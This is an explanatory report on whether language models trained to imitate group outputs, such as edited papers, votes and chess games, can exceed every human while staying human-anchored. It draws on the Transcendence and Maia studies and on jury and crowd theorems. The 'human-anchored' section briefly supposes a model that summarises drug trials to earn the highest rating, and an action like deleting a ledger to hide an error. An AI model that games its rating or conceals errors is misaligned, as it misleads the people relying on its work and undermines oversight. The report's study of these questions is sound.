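# Can learning from institutional outputs make AI superhuman yet human-anchored?

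## What are institutional outputs, and what would "superhuman yet human-anchored" mean?

An institutional output is a text, decision or label that a group of people produced through selection, editing, review, voting or division of labour. Examples are peer-reviewed papers, encyclopedia articles, committee decisions and large software projects. Such work is often better than anything one contributor could have made alone, and AI developers train language models on a lot of it. A model might therefore become better than every individual human just by imitating what human groups produce. It might also stay safe, because imitation gives it no reason to do what people would not do. The subject of this report is whether the same model can be both.

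A research paper shows what a group can add to one person's work. One researcher writes a first draft, co-authors correct it, referees object to parts of it and editors ask for changes. The co-authors' changes are mostly not visible to outsiders, but journals keep the submitted version, which can be compared with the published one. *Changes to Research Article Abstracts Between Submission and Publication*, by Kotanidis, Gorey and colleagues, made this comparison for 1,360 articles that the New England Journal of Medicine received in 2022, most of which were published in other journals. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the median similarity between the two abstracts was 0.71. Blinded physicians then compared the abstracts of randomised trials on design, primary outcome, adverse events and conclusion. HealthDay (2025) reports that the abstract improved in 59 percent of the 496 trials.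 The share was 72.1 percent at the five most cited general medical journals and 48.3 percent elsewhere. The investigators were editors and editorial fellows at the New England Journal, so they may have had an interest in finding that editing helps.

Broader studies suggest a smaller gain from peer review. *Tracking claim changes from preprint to publication across 72,644 biomedical studies* (2026) used a language model to compare each paper's main claim before and after peer review. The claim stayed the same in 39.8 percent of pairs, changed slightly in 50.0 percent and changed substantially in 10.2 percent. Claims became more cautious twice as often as they became more confident. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* found that published versions reported only 4.7 percentage points more of the items on a checklist than their preprints did. *From peer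 review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) found that 29.7 percent of reviews at a large 2025 conference on language technology had a different score after the authors replied. The papers under review changed more in their methods and results sections than in their introductions and conclusions.

Malički, Jerončić and colleagues, in *Differences Between Manuscript Versions*, pooled 67 studies and concluded that primary conclusions rarely change. Kotanidis and colleagues, however, found that the conclusion was the part of the abstract that changed most often. Both are probably right, because an editor who makes the authors tone down a sentence changes the stated conclusion but not the finding. If so, changes after submission mostly correct and temper what the authors already knew. A model that imitates published papers gets text with fewer errors and overstatements, which is useful, but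 the referees have added few discoveries. Any larger advantage of groups must come from elsewhere, such as collaboration before submission or the choice of which papers to publish.

### Kinds of institutional output

A pooled output combines people's separate answers using a rule, such as a vote or an average. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of what groups can do that individuals cannot, cites a 1924 experiment in which people estimated an object's weight. The group averages were more accurate than the individual estimates.

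Selection works differently, because the group need not change the text. When journals accept some papers and reject others, the information is in which papers were accepted and where. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses "institutional traces" to mean the record of what a field published and in which tier of journal. It cites a finding that individual referees agree at barely above chance, but argues that thousands of their noisy decisions together produce a fairly consistent ranking.

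Wikipedia is the standard example of an edited output. Later contributors rewrite what earlier ones wrote, and the current text is what has survived. In an adjudicated output, a panel settles its disagreements and issues a single label. Gong and colleagues needed an adjudicated output to set up their study. In seven of their eight fields, experts nominated journals for four prestige tiers, the team checked the nominations against citation figures and recognised journal lists, and consultation continued until the answers converged.

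Finally, jointly built outputs have parts made by different people. A large software project may contain more code than any one of its programmers has read. AI Impacts gives the example of a hospital, which can perform many more kinds of procedures than any one person working there.

Most real examples mix these. Co-authors jointly build a paper, referees and editors edit it, and a journal selects it. A reader who sees only the printed version cannot tell which step was responsible for which sentence. The next section covers why groups so often do better than their members (errors cancel, specialists divide the work, people catch each other's mistakes) and the cases where they do worse.

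### How a model imitates

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train it by showing it real text and adjusting it to lower the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model confidently predicted it, but a lot if the model was confident in a different token.

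Suppose 70 of 100 editors complete a sentence with "suggests" and 30 with "proves". A model that gives "suggests" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61 on that word. A model that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of about 1.39, because it gives a probability of only 0.01 to the word that 30 of the editors chose. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the editors' frequencies, regardless of which word is correct.

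The user can still depart from those frequencies by changing the temperature, a setting for sampling from a model. Lowering it makes the most probable answer more frequent. At a temperature of 1 the model above keeps the 70 to 30 split, at 0.5 the split becomes roughly 84 to 16, and close to zero the model writes "suggests" every time. It then follows the majority more consistently than perhaps any single editor did.

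A model that has had only this training, on a very large body of text, is called a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data along with the model. Its main training mix held 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 percent came from web pages, 13.6 percent from academic PDFs, 6.89 percent from code on GitHub, under one percent from scientific preprints, and 0.04 percent from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Other developers' mixes look similar. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 70 percent web text and 8.6 percent code for the first stage of training, with encyclopedias among the minor categories. Three recent mixes compared in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) contain 77 to 93 percent web text.

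None of these categories separates individual from institutional writing. Web pages include both edited newspapers and personal complaints, academic PDFs need not have passed peer review, and GitHub hosts both huge collaborations and one-person projects. Context, such as the format of a journal article, gives a model some clues about the source, but the loss is computed the same way for both kinds of writing. The usual quality filtering doesn't fix this either. The Olmo team repeated its highest-scoring web pages up to seven times, but the program that scored them was trained mainly on chat and question-and-answer text as examples of good writing, so it favours pages that read like helpful answers, whether or not any group checked them.

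A current base model may already be imitating machines as well as people, which matters for any argument that depends on the demonstrator (the person or group whose behaviour a model imitates) being human. After the main training stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens. By their own labels, a little over half of those were synthetic, including worked reasoning from other AI models.

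Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and can use the same loss. Gong and colleagues paired short descriptions of research ideas with the prestige tier of the journal that published each one, then trained models to predict the tier from the description. In management research, 4,479 such pairs were enough.

Reinforcement learning (RL) instead scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not a human would have done the same. In the example of the editors, a reward for "suggests" pushes its probability towards 1 regardless of the 70 to 30 split. If the model happens to try a third word that no editor used, and that word scores higher still, training will push towards it.

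### Where the question came from

Imitation was common in machine learning well before chatbots. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, called it "a dominant training paradigm", though people in the field did not usually think of it that way. Image recognisers copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, which pursue a score. Christiano thought researchers working on how to keep AI under control gave too much weight to these exceptions.

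In 2019 a participant in an online forum for alignment researchers turned the observation into a proposal and asked whether one could just imitate humans. Developers would record what a group of people do at a computer, train a model to copy them, and run many fast copies. The people would work together in one house, so the proposal was already to imitate a small institution.

### Four grades of "superhuman"

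The word covers at least four different achievements, and evidence for one of them often gets quoted in support of another.

- **Better than the average contributor.** A model trained on the games of a chess club reaches this grade if it beats a typical member, even if it always loses to the club champion.
- **Better than the best contributor.** *Transcendence* (2024) reports chess models that outplayed the people whose games they had trained on, when sampled at low temperature. Transcendence has since become the technical name for an imitating model that scores higher than every source of its training data. The same work adds that its evidence is of errors averaging out, with no sign of new abstract reasoning.
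- **Better than the group's pooled answer.** On management research ideas, the best single model of Gong and colleagues picked the right tier 59.2 percent of the time, where a majority vote of journal editors and board members managed 41.6 percent. Only about three experts rated each idea, so this was a small vote to beat. The tier is also a record of where a paper appeared, and the study itself treats it as a proxy for quality.
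- **Better than any human group so far.** Chess programs qualify, since no team of grandmasters would now expect to beat one. But the strongest of them got there by optimising for wins and not by copying people, so they are no evidence that imitation can do it.

A model that meets a higher grade does not always meet the lower ones. A crowd that shares a mistake can outvote its best member, and a model could then beat the pooled answer while still being worse than that person.

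Superhuman breadth is also different from superhuman skill in a single field. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that models trained to mimic humans "display capabilities beyond the scope of any one person". One way to do this is to combine knowledge from many fields, as a hospital does. A model that knows a fair amount of law, chemistry and Finnish will beat every individual on a test that covers all three, but may still lose to a specialist on each part. A claim that a model is superhuman therefore means little unless it specifies the task and the people the model is compared with.

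A commenter on the AI Impacts page argues that corporations are not superintelligent, because outsiders can often see their mistakes and say how to do better, which nobody watching a strong chess program can do. Someone replies on the page that superiority is relative, since an institution can be much more capable than the person trying to control it and still less capable than a better institution. That seems right, and it is enough to make institutional outputs worth imitating. It also means that an AI that only matched them would still have plenty of room to improve.

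### Three senses of "human-anchored"

In the first sense, the model is unlikely to do what its demonstrators would almost never do. If no accountant in the training data deleted a ledger to hide an error, a good imitator gives that action a very low probability. In the second sense, people can check the model's work, as when a proof comes in steps that a referee can follow or a program comes with tests that anyone can run. In the third sense, the model pursues aims that people recognise. A model that summarises drug trials to help doctors choose better treatments has such an aim, but one that summarises them in whatever way earns the highest rating may not.

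A system can have one of these properties without the others. The tier-predicting models of Gong and colleagues answer with one of four labels that the field itself uses, so they have little room to do anything strange. But they give no reasons, so an editor who disagrees has nothing to inspect. In that study, training a model directly on the labels gave higher accuracy than training it by RL to reason before answering, even though answers with reasoning are easier to check. A chess program is nearly the reverse. Everyone understands that its goal is to win, but it can play moves that no human would have played.

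### Two separate questions

The capability question is whether training on institutional outputs makes a model superhuman, and in which grade. The safety question is whether the model stays human-anchored as that happens, and in which sense. A perfect imitation of a mediocre committee would be anchored in the first sense but not superhuman in any grade. RL against a scoring rule can produce a model that beats every human group at the scored task, but nothing in the procedure keeps its behaviour close to anything a person would do.

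AI Impacts raises the same issue about human organisations, asking whether the controls on them work only by making the group less capable or whether some keep working as the group gets smarter. Christiano expected imitation to cause trouble indirectly. The techniques would probably not become dangerous as they scaled up, but they might "simply stop working and so be replaced or augmented". Augmenting them is now ordinary practice. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 is trained first by imitation, then on preferred and rejected answers, and then with RL, and Ettinger and colleagues report gains at every stage. If the decisive gains come from the later stages, a proof that imitation is safe would not cover the training that produced them.

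## When does a group judge better than its best member?

A group that votes can be right more often than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed this in 1785 with his jury theorem. The theorem covers a majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong gives no clue about the others. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100 percent as the group grows.

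For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the formula is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. Eleven voters who are each right 60 percent of the time give a majority that is right about 75 percent of the time, and 101 such voters reach about 98 percent. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25 percent of the time, so voting makes a bad group worse.

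These voters are all equally good, so the best member is easy to beat. If an expert who is right 90 percent of the time replaces one of the eleven, the majority's accuracy improves to about 81 percent, but the group would do better to ask the expert than to vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable. Adding a weaker member lowers the average accuracy but also makes it easier for the group to outvote one person's mistake, and either effect can be larger.

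### Shared mistakes

Real voters are rarely independent, even if they vote in secret and never speak to each other. They may have heard the same lying witness, learned the same flawed method or sat in the same hot room.

Suppose the evidence is clear in 75 percent of court cases and misleading in the rest. Each juror is right in 70 percent of clear cases and 30 percent of misleading ones, which comes to 60 percent overall, as before. A jury of eleven now gets about 71 percent of cases right, and a jury of a million gets only 75 percent, because it is right in practically every clear case and wrong in practically every misleading one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point, that the evidence limits how accurate a group can be.

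Dietrich (2008), in *The premises of Condorcet's jury theorem are not simultaneously justified*, argues that this problem is general. Condorcet's theorem requires jurors to be competent and their errors to be independent. Across all cases, the jurors in the example are competent, but their errors are correlated. Within the misleading cases alone, their errors are independent, but the jurors are no longer competent.

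The same thing happens with numerical estimates. Suppose n people estimate a quantity, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of s, and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so

variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first does not. With s = 10, the typical error of the average is:

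| People | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 4.5 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the average of a hundred people's estimates is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones, and a single expert with a typical error of 4 beats a crowd of any size. The formula also leaves out any bias that everyone shares, which averaging does not reduce. If a model that imitates many people in effect averages their judgments, as the next section discusses, it has the same limits.

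### Beating the average member is easy

A simple identity relates a crowd's error to the errors of its members. Call the true value t, the estimates x₁ to xₙ and their average m. Each person's error splits into two parts:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term disappears, because deviations from an average add up to zero, and rearranging gives

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

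The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. Diversity cannot be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the members' average.

This identity doesn't guarantee that the group will beat its best member. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 102 and 120. Their average is 104, with a squared error of 16. The identity holds, because the average individual squared error of 168 minus the diversity of 152 is 16, but the person who guessed 102 has a squared error of only 4. If the third person had guessed 108, the average would have been exactly right and better than every individual guess. Averaging can beat the best member when errors fall on both sides of the truth and roughly balance.

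Adding diversity can make a crowd less accurate, because it can also raise the average individual error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) argues that ability and diversity do not play symmetric roles in the identity. In the example, if the third guess is 150, diversity rises from 152 to 672, but the average individual error rises even more, and the crowd's squared error goes from 16 to 196.

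Even a group that judges "better than the average member" can do worse than most of its members. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about geography and crime in Switzerland. The plain average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3 percent of cases. The country's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the average guess was 2,644 because a few wild guesses pulled it up. Those guesses also raised the average individual error, so the crowd's error could be smaller than that average but larger than most members' errors.

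The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses, was closer than the individual in 77.1 percent of cases. For population density, the geometric mean was 132. Whether this crowd looked wise therefore depended on the averaging rule, and Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that the many reasonable rules leave room for tuning.

### When people see each other's answers

The Zurich experiment mainly tested what happens when members of a crowd learn what the others think. In groups of twelve, students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw nothing on some questions, the group's average on others, and everyone's individual guesses on the rest. The experimenters paid them for accuracy and gave no reward for agreeing.

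Seeing other people's guesses made the students' own guesses much less diverse but hardly changed the group's error. By the identity above, their guesses must have become more accurate on average. But the truth ended up further from the middle of the guesses, so someone who relied on the group's range of opinion would have been more likely to miss it. The students nonetheless became more confident.

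Other experiments have found that social influence helps, as *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes in its review of the conflicting results. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the Zurich findings with a mathematical model and concludes that influence can't be called good or bad overall, because its effect depends on how diverse and how accurate the group was at the start. In the Zurich data, for example, the students' typical guesses were too low, and the plain average that some of them saw was much too high, so by luck it pulled them slightly towards the truth.

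The group's confidence may be the bigger problem for a model that imitates institutional outputs. A committee report usually records what the members agreed on after discussion, and the agreement looks the same whether they shared good evidence or just followed each other.

### Can diversity trump ability?

Averages and votes combine answers that people already have, but groups can also search for an answer together. Hong and Page found in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a randomly chosen team could outperform a team of the best individual performers in such a search. They argued that the best performers tend to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places.

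The evidence was a computer simulation and a theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues reran a version of the simulation in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*. The possible answers are 2,000 points on a loop, each with a random value from 1 to 100. Each problem solver has a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (12, 4, 5). It tries jumping ahead by each of those distances in turn and moves whenever the new point has a higher value. Team members take turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck, until none of them can find a higher value. Teams of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best individual solvers. The random team won in 97.6 percent of runs.

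The theorem is much weaker than it sounds. Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* explains it with a die whose faces stand for six different problem solvers, one of whom is the best. Fifty rolls pick a team of fifty, with copies allowed, that almost certainly includes all six solvers. Keeping the fifty best from 10,000 rolls instead gives a team of fifty copies of the best solver. The theorem's assumptions imply that copies add nothing, that the best solver alone sometimes fails, and that all six together always succeed. The theorem therefore compares all six solvers, including the best, with the best one working alone, and its assumptions guarantee that the six do better.

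Thompson also found a counterexample to the published theorem, which omitted the condition that no two solutions have exactly the same value. Page's reply appears at the end of The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited 'diversity trumps ability' study*, a partisan article that takes Thompson's side. Page answered that exact ties have zero probability when values are random, and that social scientists exclude them by convention. He said the theorem was an extreme case, meant to show that a random group could win at all, and that the simulation suggested diverse groups often win outside the theorem's conditions too. He agreed that one can also construct conditions where ability wins. This is a good defence of the research but a retreat from his 2007 book, where he compared the claim's certainty to that of 1 + 1 = 2.

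Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but found that teams built to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median random team, and concluded that randomness was responsible, not diversity. Grim and colleagues raise a probably more important objection, that the best performers on a random landscape are mostly lucky. They are hardly experts, because their skill doesn't carry over to new problems. In one run, all of the top nine solvers used the numbers 4 and 12, but in the next two runs none of the top nine did.

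They then made the landscape smoother, so that nearby points had similar values, as when a small change to a recipe makes a small change to the taste. Solvers who did well on one smooth landscape tended to do well on others, and teams of the best performers now beat random teams. When solvers could draw on a larger range of numbers, random teams won again. When all team members instead worked on the current best answer at the same time, mixed teams of experts and random members did best.

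Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been too quick to call the theorem irrelevant to real democracies. The theorem shows that a team can beat its best member if someone else can continue where that member gets stuck. How often real teams include such a person is an empirical question.

### Experiments with real groups

Most experiments have found that groups do better than individuals, and AI Impacts lists several of them in its survey. Groups completed mazes faster and with fewer wrong turns. In a 1938 study, they beat individuals at completing vocabulary tests, limericks and crosswords, but not at making crosswords. In a 1952 study of games like twenty questions, pairs beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

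Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and this general ability was not strongly correlated with either the average or the highest intelligence in the group. AI Impacts reads the study as showing that the members' ability to coordinate mattered more. So adding one very intelligent person may do little for a group that works badly together. But these correlations don't establish whether the groups beat their own best members.

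A group can outperform individuals in general just by recognising a correct answer when one member finds it, so comparisons with them do not settle the question either. Suppose four people each have an independent 30 percent chance of solving a puzzle. The chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. If the others always recognise the solution, the group solves about 76 percent of such puzzles, far more than any member does alone, although on each puzzle it does no better than its best member on that puzzle.

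A group can judge better than its best member when a correct answer is easy to recognise once someone has found it, as in most crosswords and many proofs. When the correct answer is hard to demonstrate, a group can be persuaded to accept a wrong one, and *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems of this kind.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played an internet game against a "World" team of more than 50,000 people, who had a day for each move and chose it by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and later said that no other game had taken as much effort. Four young players recommended moves to the voters, and one of them, Irina Krush, worked with volunteers who analysed positions in an online forum, so the World's play was not simply the average of its voters' ideas. The team surely played far better than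 its typical voter, but we don't know whether it played better than Krush would have on her own with the same four months, and this was only one game.

### What averaging cannot do

Averaging and voting need answers to the same question in a comparable form. Five bridge designs, for example, can't be averaged into a sixth. Most of what makes institutional outputs impressive comes from other processes.

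One way a group can judge better than its best member is by dividing the work. Suppose a report has four technical parts and is useful only if all four are right. A generalist who gets each part right 70 percent of the time produces a sound report about 24 percent of the time. Four specialists who each get their own part right 95 percent of the time produce one about 81 percent of the time, assuming the parts fit together. None of the specialists could have written the whole report that well alone, and four generalists would not gain the specialists' training by voting.

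A group can also do better than its best member by catching errors. In a 1932 experiment in the AI Impacts survey, groups of four worked on reasoning problems, two of which nobody solved. On those two, most of the suggestions that the groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had usually rejected them. People seem better at finding mistakes in other people's ideas than in their own. If each of three readers independently catches half of the errors in a draft, only an eighth of the errors remain. But correlated errors limit checking just as they limit averaging. If a fifth of the errors are of a kind that nobody in the field would notice, adding readers won't remove them.

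People can also build on earlier work. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared chains of people who each improved the previous person's solution with groups who worked separately and then kept the best solution. Which method did better depended on the people's skill and the complexity of the problem.

These differences affect what a model can learn by imitating the results. It can learn the majority's answer from many separate answers. But the specialists' report contains knowledge that none of the generalists had. A corrected draft no longer contains the mistakes that the readers found, so the model may learn what a good draft looks like without learning how to find the errors in a bad one.

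### Are institutions already superintelligent?

People sometimes describe corporations as superintelligences that already exist, because organisations can do so much that individuals cannot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects this description in a comment on the AI Impacts page. The comparison with chess programs uses the standard of "instrumental efficiency". An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot find a better way to achieve its goals than the one it chooses.

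Corporations clearly fail this test. Yudkowsky points out that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake. They had no way to profit from correcting it, so it continued. If companies were efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear plant humans can imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

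The reply is that superiority is relative, and that markets are the better institution because they draw on the knowledge of many more people. On this view, corporations are still worth studying because their history may include examples of people trying to constrain an institution before it became more capable than they were.

Yudkowsky is right about the word "superintelligence", but that standard is much stricter than beating every member. The eleven voters at the start of this section judge better as a group than any one of them does alone, yet the majority is wrong about a quarter of the time. In nearly all of those cases, at least one voter had the right answer. So the fact that somebody can usually point out an institution's mistakes proves little unless the same person can do it consistently. The chief executive's case is more serious because there were many critics and the company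 still did not act on what they knew. A model that learned to imitate the board's decisions would have kept the chief executive too.

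## How can a model that only imitates beat everyone it imitates?

People who train machines by imitation usually expect them to perform no better than the experts they imitate. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a performance "ceiling" set by the demonstrations, even when the imitation is perfect. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, says that people are often confused about how an agent that only mimics an expert could match or outperform that expert.

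Some experiments do hit such a ceiling. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a small neural network learned a tabletop ball game by copying computer-generated expert play. Increasing the data from 80,000 recorded steps to 5 million made it noticeably better at copying the expert, but it stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert regardless of the amount of data.

A chess program called Maia did better than the people it copied. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine versions, each trained to predict the moves of players within a narrow band of ratings, and report that each plays above its band. Maia picks the move that players at its level are most likely to make, so playing it is like playing "a committee of 1100-rated players" who average out their individual mistakes. The version trained on players rated 1100 to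 1200 reached about 1500, roughly the average rating on Lichess, the free site that supplied the games. This result inspired *Transcendence*, which named the effect and described it mathematically.

### Why a perfect imitator is only average

*Transcendence* starts with k demonstrators. In a situation x, such as a chess position, demonstrator i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y | x). To build the training data, we take a situation, pick one of the demonstrators at random with equal chances, and record that person's answer. Training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its data, so with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, it learns the mixture

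f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x)

A reward then scores every answer, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns over the test situations. The model transcends its demonstrators if

R(model) > the largest of R(f₁), ..., R(fₖ)

Beating the average demonstrator is not enough.

A model that samples directly from the mixture never manages this. Each of its answers is equivalent to an answer from a randomly chosen demonstrator, so

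R(f̄) = (1/k) × Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

If three demonstrators score 50, 60 and 70, a model that imitates them perfectly scores 60. It equals the best of them only when all three are equally good. The proof assumes that the model answers with the probabilities it learned and that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question, which is rarely true of real writing.

### Low temperature works like a vote

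Lowering the temperature changes those probabilities. The usual formula raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new p(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

*Transcendence* uses a slightly different formula in its proofs, but under both formulas only the most probable answer survives as T approaches zero.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the demonstrators choose the right one 40 percent of the time and each wrong one 20 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model is also right 40 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, giving 0.16 for the right answer and 0.04 for each wrong one. These add up to 0.28, so the model is now right 0.16/0.28, or 57 percent, of the time. If the model always gives its top answer, it is right every time.

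Now suppose that the demonstrators are still right 40 percent of the time, but that 45 percent of their answers are the same popular misconception, with the rest split between the other two options. The model's accuracy becomes:

| Temperature | Scattered errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 24% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

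The demonstrators are equally good in both columns. In the second, lowering the temperature helps slightly at first, because it removes the two unpopular answers, but then it makes the model give the misconception almost every time. This is the problem of correlated errors from the previous section. *Transcendence* proves that, in general, a model beats the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if its most probable answers do.

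The paper calls this a majority vote, but a plurality is enough. Condorcet's voters had to be right more than half the time because they had only two options. With four options, the correct answer wins easily with 40 percent of the vote if the wrong votes are scattered among the other three.

The model's probabilities also reflect how likely each demonstrator was to give each answer, while an ordinary vote includes only each person's favourite. Suppose the right answer is B. One person answers A 55 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C 5 percent, and another answers C 55 percent of the time, B 40 percent and A 5 percent. If each votes for their favourite, B gets no votes. But an equal mixture of the two gives B 40 percent and A and C 30 percent each, so the cooled model answers B.

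A model can outperform a demonstrator even when it learns from only one. Suppose someone knows the right answer but makes a random mistake one time in ten. The mistakes are spread across different wrong answers, so the right answer is still the most common, and an imitator sampled at low temperature gives it every time. This doesn't contradict the Klask result, because the expert there may have made few random errors for the copy to remove.

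Specialists can also outvote a crowd of people who know nothing. Suppose ten people answer a question with four options, and one knows the answer while the other nine guess at random. The right answer gets 32.5 percent of the votes on average, 10 from the specialist and 22.5 from the guessers, while each wrong answer gets 22.5 percent. If every topic has one such specialist, the cooled model is right on all topics, although each of its demonstrators is ignorant of most of them. This only works if the errors are spread out, because three people who had read the same wrong article would outvote the specialist.

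The theory treats each answer as one unit, but a language model chooses one token at a time. The chess models in *Transcendence* write their moves one character at a time. Suppose 40 percent of players would move a knight to f3, written Nf3, and the other 60 percent are evenly split between two rook moves, both starting with R. Nf3 is the most popular move, but the cooled model moves a rook because R is the most popular first character. This could matter more in ordinary language, where people can phrase the same answer in dozens of ways.

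### The chess experiment

To test the theory, *Transcendence* used about a billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. It trained models with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the text of the games. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model saw only the moves and result of each game, without the rules of chess, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

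Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper reports a rating closer to 1450 for the model limited to 1000. Even a gain of 450 points is large, since the standard rating formula predicts that a player with that lead will score about 93 percent. At a temperature of 1, the models did not beat their best demonstrators, as the proof predicts. The model limited to 1500 did not beat that limit at any temperature.

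To find where the gain came from, the team also analyzed 100 games by the model limited to 1000. They used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each move it made and after moves it might have made at a temperature of 1. Cooling raised the average chance from 37.8 to about 40 percent. The improvement was small for most moves but exceeded 5 percentage points in some positions. The cooled model also agreed with Stockfish's first choice 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent.

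This pattern fits the idea that the vote mainly prevents blunders. Weak players can play reasonably for most of a game and then lose their queen. If they lose it in different ways and at different moments, no single blunder is the most common move.

But chess players also share some of their blunders. An account of the Maia research (University of Toronto, 2020) notes that random blunders would have been impossible to predict, yet Maia predicted the exact mistake more than 25 percent of the time, even when the player had thrown away a queen. In those positions the blunder is the model's top choice, so a vote would select it too. This probably helps explain why a vote of millions of weak players produces an average player and not a master.

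*Transcendence* includes a smaller test on language, in which models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages and scored better at lower temperatures. But this compares each model only with itself at different temperatures, so it doesn't show that any of them beat the people who wrote their training data.

### Why didn't the third model improve?

*Transcendence* attributes this to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may play much like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is more than random mistakes. Stronger players may share the same gaps in understanding, which voting cannot fill.

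To check this, the team measured how much players disagreed about what to do in the same position. They used normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players spread evenly over all legal moves. Disagreement was highest in the games limited to 1000, lower in those limited to 1300 and lowest in those limited to 1500.

The order is what the explanation predicts, but the support is weak. The team could only measure positions that had occurred more than 100 times, about 2,700 to 3,200 for each set of games. These were openings, the start of the middlegame and some endgames. After about move 16, most positions occur only once, which is too few to show how much players would have disagreed. We don't know whether the few positions where cooling helped most were among the ones measured. Entropy is also ambiguous, because it can fall when players share a misconception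 or when more of them find the best move.

Model size is a rival explanation. All three models reached about 1500 regardless of their training data, and this may be as well as models this small can play. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model of the same size on 16 million Lichess games with an average rating of 1,690, and it played below that level. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, reports that one such model reached about 1300 after a day of training and another reached 1500 after a few more days. The training games for this project included 5 million in which Stockfish played White at a rating of 3200, so the demonstrators' skill was hardly the limit. However, Karvonen's ratings and the Lichess ratings are on different scales, so the two figures of 1500 may not represent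 the same strength.

Maia is also evidence against the diversity explanation. Anderson and colleagues say that every version of Maia plays above its rating band, although their announcement gives no ratings to support this. If they are right, the effect continues up to players rated 1900. Maia uses a different kind of network that takes the board position as input, so it may have been able to use data that a small text model could not.

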